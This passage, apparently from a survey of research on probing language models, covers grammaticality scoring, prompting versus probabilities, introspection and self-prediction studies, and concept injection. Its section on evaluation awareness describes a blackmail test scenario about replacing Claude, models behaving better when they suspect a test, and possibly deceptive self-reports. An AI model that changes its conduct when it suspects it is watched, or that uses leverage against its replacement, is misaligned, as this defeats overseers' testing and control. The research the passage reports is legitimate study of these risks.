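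Length matters because every extra word adds surprisal. A long, well-formed sentence can easily be less probable than a short, ungrammatical one. One correction for both problems, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), subtracts each word's general frequency and averages over the N words:

SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log p(word | earlier words) − log p(word)]

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. For example, GPT-2 gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Minimal pairs work when the two sentences convey nearly the same message, because the message's probability then affects both about equally.

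Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, when a grammatical sentence had a high probability, its ungrammatical partner usually had a fairly high probability too. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. This limit held for all five scores they tried, including SLOR.

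A model that has learned grammar poorly would produce this overlap, but so would a good model given sentences with very different messages. Critics have taken the overlap as evidence that models do not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the results for matched pairs suggest that differences in message explain it for most of the sentences. Researchers who use surprisal as a probe therefore can't rely on a fixed number of bits to identify a violated expectation.

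### Reading the probabilities and asking the model

To find out whether a model expects "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can read the probabilities of the two words or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy compared these approaches on six models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

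They concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Hu and colleagues later pointed out, for example, that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could follow every rule of English and still be unable to say which sentences were grammatical.

Larger models answer such questions much better, but their answers still don't closely match their probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they computed two preferences:

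- Direct: log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)
- Asked: log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question about which sentence is better, averaged over both orders of the sentences

Some of the questions were about one sentence at a time. All the models did better than chance by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure, and larger models did better when asked. Yet agreement between the methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore be accurate by both methods but make mistakes on different sentences with each.

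The sizes of the two preferences were also weakly correlated, at most 0.25 even within a single model. Song and colleagues calculated these correlations on 294 pairs that the models had disagreed about, so the correlations may be higher for ordinary sentences.

They then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. A model that used its own probabilities to answer should show this advantage. After allowing for how similar the models were, the researchers found none, and a simpler experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. The answers contained information about language, but apparently none specific to the model giving them. The researchers tested open models without special training, and they accept that other models or settings might give a different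 result.

More recent work has found cases where asking the model is the better test. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) studied emphasis. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this, marked the emphasis with capitals, bold or italics, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

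Every model beat chance on the probability measure. Asking small models for a judgement failed, but Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time when it saw both, well above its score on the probability measure. Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words without a reason, which would make both sentences improbable as replies and obscure their difference in meaning. A model asked to compare the sentences only has to read the emphasis, not produce it.

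To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold with random strings of punctuation, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell more for probabilities than for asking. The number of cases in which asking was significantly more accurate rose from 5 to 12 out of 34. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only one feature of language. In a separate check, Pasternak deleted the context that determined the right answer. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, so matching had not removed every clue.

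*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that nearly all the models it tested scored lower when judged by their word probabilities than by their answers to questions. It studied scalar inferences, such as understanding "some" to mean "not all". Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods therefore does not hold for every model and task, but their main finding that the methods measure different things still holds. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and answers to comprehending it, and recommends using both.

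Asking a model to choose between two sentences has its own confound, because the model may prefer whichever comes first, regardless of content. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the model picks the same sentence both times. Without this check, a model that always chose option 1 would get a perfect score on a test that always put the correct sentence first.

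### What post-training changes

A base model has only learned to predict text, so we can read its probabilities as a forecast of how a text will continue. Developers then post-train the model on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people prefer. After that, its probabilities also reflect what it has learned to say as an assistant.

Post-training can make a low word probability harder to interpret. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives "died" a low probability in a sentence about a patient with an untreated infection. The chatbot may expect the patient to recover, or post-training may have trained it to avoid blunt statements, and the surprisal would be the same either way.

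Song and colleagues provide some evidence that post-training shifts these preferences. Base models' sentence preferences differed significantly from those of their post-trained versions. The study found no significant difference between models that differed only in their random starting point, but few models were available with several starting points, so this comparison was less likely to detect a difference.

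The shift may not matter for every use. Pasternak cites a 2024 paper by Kauf and colleagues, which concluded that probabilities remain a reliable estimate of how plausible a sentence is in both base and post-trained models. Pasternak's results suggest that the probabilities become less reliable when the sentences are unlike anything the model would normally write. But all 17 models in the experiment were post-trained, so it can't show how much of the problem post-training caused. A researcher who has the base version can run the same pairs on both versions. Otherwise, it helps to choose sentences that the assistant would be equally willing to write.

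Many developers do not give outsiders their models' word probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Whether a model expects a test

Some of the expectations that matter most for safety are about the model's own situation. A model that expects a test may behave better than usual, yet developers who test models in simulated emergencies assume that they would behave the same way in real ones. Output probabilities are a poor measure of whether a model expects a test, because it may represent the situation as a test and still be unlikely to write "this is a test".

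Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this expectation in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which writes descriptions of a model's activations. In one test, the model receives information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

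Autoencoder descriptions contain many false claims, and nobody can observe the model's belief to check this one. The researchers therefore changed situations in ways that should raise or lower the belief, and examined whether their measure moved in the same direction. They scored each transcript as follows:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out the commands it sent to tools.
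2. Have the autoencoder describe the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model, the grader, judge whether each description refers to a test. If at least one of the 50 does, count the transcript as showing awareness.
4. Have a separate grader check whether the model itself wrote that it might be in a test.

Grading was difficult because a description can mention an exam-like format without implying that the model is being tested. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a set of science questions used to test AI systems, as implying a test, but not a description of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, though this does not show that the descriptions were true.

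### Three changes to the situation

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations, seven about safety and nine about capabilities, with real conversations and coding sessions. The table combines figures from their paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| Source of transcripts | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
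| Ordinary coding sessions in Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% is 2 of 50 Anthropic coding sessions, and in both the users were discussing how to design evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as the approximate false-alarm rate. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. With only 50 sessions, though, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The SWE-bench result is clearly above that range, but a result of 6% or 7% would fall within it.

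The measure failed on the blackmail test, where it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention a test, so the autoencoder can miss awareness that is plain from the text.

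For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. They obtained the direction by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. They added it at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "being tested" raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it. The six included two sets of exam questions on which the model never mentioned a test.

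They also re-examined nine safety evaluations from an earlier audit that had steered the model away from awareness. In six, measured and stated awareness were near zero from the start. In the other three, both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

This is a weaker test of belief than it may seem, because the researchers changed every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. Adding information about tests to an activation should change its description whether or not the model comes to expect a test. The result is still useful because it shows that the autoencoder detects this direction and doesn't just write about tests at random.

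For the third comparison, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry problem had asked the model to identify a compound from a list of measurements and four lettered options. In the new version, a user says hello, explains that they just made a compound in the lab, gives the same measurements, and asks which of four compounds it is. Measured awareness was equal or lower in all 11 evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance and some scores had little room to fall.

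### Belief, topic and style

All three results went in the predicted direction, including for evaluations in which the model wrote nothing about a test. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing, because a measure that produced random claims would be unlikely to pass all three comparisons.

It is less clear that this is an expectation of being tested. The rewritten chemistry problem differs from the original in tone and layout as well as realism. A model could represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing "someone is examining me", much as a teacher recognises an exam question in a textbook. The two false alarms in the coding sessions are examples of this confusion, because the users were discussing evaluations but not evaluating the model.

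Some of the recognition may also come from the autoencoder, as it may have in the auditing game. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named SWE-bench, but it could have identified the benchmark from the gist of a coding problem even if the model had not done so at that point.

Varying style and situation independently would help separate these explanations, as IntPhys 2 did with the ball and the obstacle. Researchers could collect exam-style questions that real users had pasted in for help with homework, and casually worded requests from evaluations. If measured awareness followed the wording, it would be a reaction to style. The case for an expectation would be stronger if awareness followed other clues that the situation was a test while the wording stayed the same. The real conversations that the researchers included because users had made harmful requests partly serve this purpose,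 since they resemble safety tests in content.

The score has no direct meaning either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and that the rule of counting a mention in any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If mentions of a test were spread independently across tokens, the model that scored 26% with 50 tokens would score about 6% with 10 and 70% with 200. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, which describes the 26% as the share of problems on which Claude is aware of being evaluated.

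A simpler method would be to show the model the transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that this might work, but give two reasons for preferring the autoencoder. A model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it had not put together while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. The first objection is fair, but it also applies to the autoencoder to some extent. The second would matter most for a model that was hiding its suspicions, which this experiment did not test.

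## Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided asking Claude directly whether it expected a test, partly because a deceptive model might lie. But some of a model's claims about itself are easy to check. If a model predicts what it would do in a situation, researchers can put it in that situation and compare its behaviour with the prediction.

### Scoring a prediction

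Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this into a test with three steps:

1. Ask a hypothetical question. In one example, the model has to suppose that someone asked it to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" and give the second character of its output. It answers "i".
2. In a separate conversation, ask the model to complete the sentence. It writes "Kingdom of Nejd".
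3. Compare the two. The second character of "Kingdom" is "i", so the prediction is correct.

The question is about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the word "suppose" and complete the sentence. The researchers also asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They did not allow a chain of thought, which would have let the model write out its answer and inspect it.

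These scores should be compared with a baseline, which is the score a model would get by always predicting its most common answer. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "even". Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as this baseline, and GPT-4o averaged 32.6%. After fine-tuning on about 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on kinds of prompt that it had not trained on.

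### Self-trained and cross-trained models

GPT-4o may have improved only because the training examples showed how it behaves, which any model could learn from them. To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained one model on records of its own behaviour and a second model on the same records. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on new prompts. If the first model does better, it may be using information that the records don't contain.

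| Behaviour to predict | Model trained on itself | Other model trained on the same records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether "Are you sure?" changes its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In the first two rows, each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Lack of data doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The training questions may have handicapped the second model by addressing it as "you" while teaching it another model's behaviour, but the researchers expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this.

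The self-trained models also predicted how likely their answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. For Llama, the average gap between predicted and actual percentages fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 with self-training, but only to 21.3 when a cross-trained model made the predictions. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, not these percentages.

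The advantage was small for GPT-3.5, which predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 points better than another model did. No model had an advantage in predicting whether a user's opinion or the question "Are you sure?" would sway it. Models also couldn't beat the baseline when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write or whether their review of a film would be positive.

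Karvonen and colleagues later cited the study as finding no privileged access, which is true of the questions about hints and pressure from users, but other papers cite it as evidence for privileged access, which the results on short answers support. The negative results matter most for explaining behaviour, because an auditor is more likely to ask whether a user's opinion swayed the model than to ask for the second letter of its answer.

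### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison to a model's internals. (This is a different team from the one that tested activation verbalizers on invented biographies.) They left the target model unchanged and trained other models, including copies of the target, to answer three kinds of question about it:

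- Which inputs activate a given feature? The explainer receives the feature's direction in place of a token and writes a description such as "city names".
- What happens if we patch an activation? For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from "Rome is the capital of" substituted at one position. The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- What happens if we remove part of the input? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts its answer without the hint.

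The correct answers came from automatic labelling of features and from running the interventions. For features, a judge model compared each description with an existing label. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a trained copy of the target scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model, scored 70.3. The copy therefore outscored the unrelated model but not the closely related ones.

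Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to how closely the explainer's activations resemble the target's. The score of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when they first trained a converter to translate the target's activations into its format. Explainers with similar activations also need less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. But a model can read these activations well because it shares their format, without having any special knowledge of itself.

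For the other two kinds of question, the target was Qwen3 8B. The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Intervention | Qwen, trained on itself | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Qwen | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The hint result is harder to attribute to a shared format, because the explainer receives only text. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers would change.

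A 25-point advantage on hints seems to contradict the null results from Binder and colleagues and from the CHIVE training. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues also asked for the new answer. A copy of Qwen can find it by answering the question as if the hint were absent, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. But Qwen also did better when asked only whether the answer would change, a simpler question, scoring 87.0 against Llama's 70.5. The studies used different models, hints and scoring, so we don't know which difference matters.

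### Predictions after a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, making the explanations it learned out of date. A model that has only memorised facts about itself would keep describing its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples changed the model's behaviour, but none asked it to predict that behaviour. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

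Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied the same effect in explanations of hints and other cues. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change without the cue, using correct explanations of the original model's behaviour throughout. Training minimised

error on the explanations + λ × D(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

D is again the KL divergence, and λ sets how strongly training discourages changes in the model's behaviour. With λ = 1, the model's behaviour still drifted a little. The researchers then looked at cases where the original explanation no longer matched the new behaviour.

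In these cases, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions. The figure was 82% for judgements of people in online stories, where the cue was whether the story was about the user, and 63% for refusals, where the cue was the user's stated role. The model had therefore learned to describe its own behaviour better than the behaviour in its training examples. With λ = 0, its behaviour drifted further and the result reversed.

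Guo and colleagues suspected that the effect requires training explanations that stay roughly correct for the current model. When they varied the share of correct explanations, the effect appeared at 70% and above but disappeared at 60%. It also appeared when all the explanations described a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself then fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described Llama. This result doesn't quite fit a 70% threshold, and an experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the hypothesis. Agreement with the training explanations is probably only one of several conditions for the effect.

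In another experiment, Qwen was trained to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without explanations of those answers. It then correctly described the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time for these questions and 79.8% for new nonsense questions. A version not trained on nonsense questions predicted the trained model's behaviour only at chance. General knowledge is little help because the questions have no sensible answers.

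The researchers also patched activations between prompts and measured the effects on Qwen's answers and explanations. Patches that changed one usually changed the other, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some computation. However, the two prompts share most of their text, which may produce some correlation on its own. The correlation was 0.527 for the model trained with λ = 0, whose explanations did not follow its behaviour. Each model learned to explain only one narrow task, so these experiments don't show that it could explain an unexpected mistake in an ordinary conversation.

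### Editing an input to flip the answer

A model could also explain a decision by changing the input just enough to reverse it. To do this, the model has to predict where its decisions change, which requires more than predicting one answer. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would switch to low risk at 128. If its explanation gives 110 as a value that would have changed the rating, it is correct but doesn't show how close the decision was. An explanation that gives 132 is wrong, because the model would still rate the patient as high risk.

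Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both kinds of failure. (Mayne later led the study that introduced NSG.) They asked seven models to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every allowed combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. The researchers could therefore run a model on all of them and find the smallest edit that would flip each answer. They scored the model's own edits in two ways:

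- Validity is the share of edits that flip the answer when the model sees the edited input in a new conversation.
- Excess distance is d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest edit that works), averaged over the valid edits. Here d measures how much the features differ, on a scale where 1 is the largest difference in the dataset.

When the researchers asked for any edit that would flip the answer, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked. But its edits were larger than necessary, with excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Almost any model would call that house expensive, so the edit gives little information about how o3 makes its decisions.

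When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found the smallest edit that worked only 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Unstable decisions were not the main cause. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task.

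Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of size. The study tested ten open models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. Larger models succeeded in flipping their own answers more often (a correlation of 0.87), and the rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

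These findings are less contradictory than they seem. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so they could not have seen the improvement from very small models to medium ones. The tasks also differ. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and they do not claim that the edits were the smallest possible. Replacing "great" with "terrible" in a film review changes little of the text but moves the review well past the point where the answer flips. A model can therefore do well on their test by knowing which words make a review negative, without knowing anything specific about itself.

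Their test of prompts shows how an explanation can look better without being more faithful. When a model had to identify the main reason for its answer before editing, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they flipped the answer less often.

### General knowledge and inside information

A clinic's model could correctly predict that it would rate an 81-year-old with chest pain as urgent just because nearly every triage model would. Accurate self-prediction is therefore weak evidence of privileged access unless other models would behave differently. Even then, an outsider might predict as well after studying enough of the model's past decisions, so Binder and colleagues gave the second model the same records.

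Song and colleagues object that this design doesn't rule out another explanation. Two models trained on different data may differ in ways that help each predict itself, even if neither can introspect. Suppose both models have to predict the second letter of the word Llama would use to complete a sentence about the summit of a mountain. Llama's most likely completion is "Fuji", so it answers "u", while GPT-4o's is "Everest", so it answers "v". Llama is right because its own most likely completion is the one being predicted. It would be just as accurate about another model that completed the sentence with "Fuji".

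Binder and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer internally and then finds the second character. This would explain why they had no success with stories and reviews, which are too long to work out before writing the first word. They count self-simulation as introspection because the information comes from the model's own processing. The ability could be useful whether or not we accept that label, because a model that could simulate its answer with and without a hint could report the hint's effect, even if it had no separate knowledge of its reasons.

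Song and colleagues compared nearly identical models and found no extra self-knowledge. Li and colleagues got a similar result with feature descriptions. The strongest evidence for extra self-knowledge comes from Guo and colleagues, because they compared a trained model with the same model before training. The trained model's explanations followed its new behaviour instead of its old behaviour, which a general difference between model families can't explain. They also ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was simply easier for any model to learn.

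### Injected concepts

Researchers can also plant a cause inside the network, where it cannot be inferred from general knowledge. In concept injection, they add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text of the conversation is the same with or without the injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) compared trials with an injected concept to control trials without one.

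*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the wording of one such test. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. A language model judges the reply, which counts as identifying the concept only if it names the injected word or something closely related.

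The test has two basic scores. The hit rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports a thought, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control trials in which it does. If both rates are 30%, the reports are no evidence of detection. A 30% hit rate would be good evidence if the false-alarm rate were close to zero, even though the model missed most of the injections.

The Anthropic study found that models could sometimes recognise injection trials and name the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and said it related to text in capital letters. It did so immediately, which matters because a model that had already written several sentences about capital letters could infer the injection from its own text. Some other models also recognised injections and named the concept, but less often.

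Naming the concept is weaker evidence of detection than it looks, because an injected pattern can make related words more likely, as the edited descriptions did in the rhyming experiment. A model that says "yes" and then names the concept may be giving a report, or the injection may have made both words more likely. Researchers can test whether the "yes" is a report by injecting the same pattern and asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". If the model answers "yes" to those too, its apparent detections come from a general bias toward saying "yes".

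A report that correctly identifies an injected concept can still contain invented details. Claude also described the injected thought as "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that the prompt may have encouraged these descriptions and that they may have no basis in the model's internal states. The researchers could check the concept Claude named because they had injected it, but they had no record of how intense the thought was.
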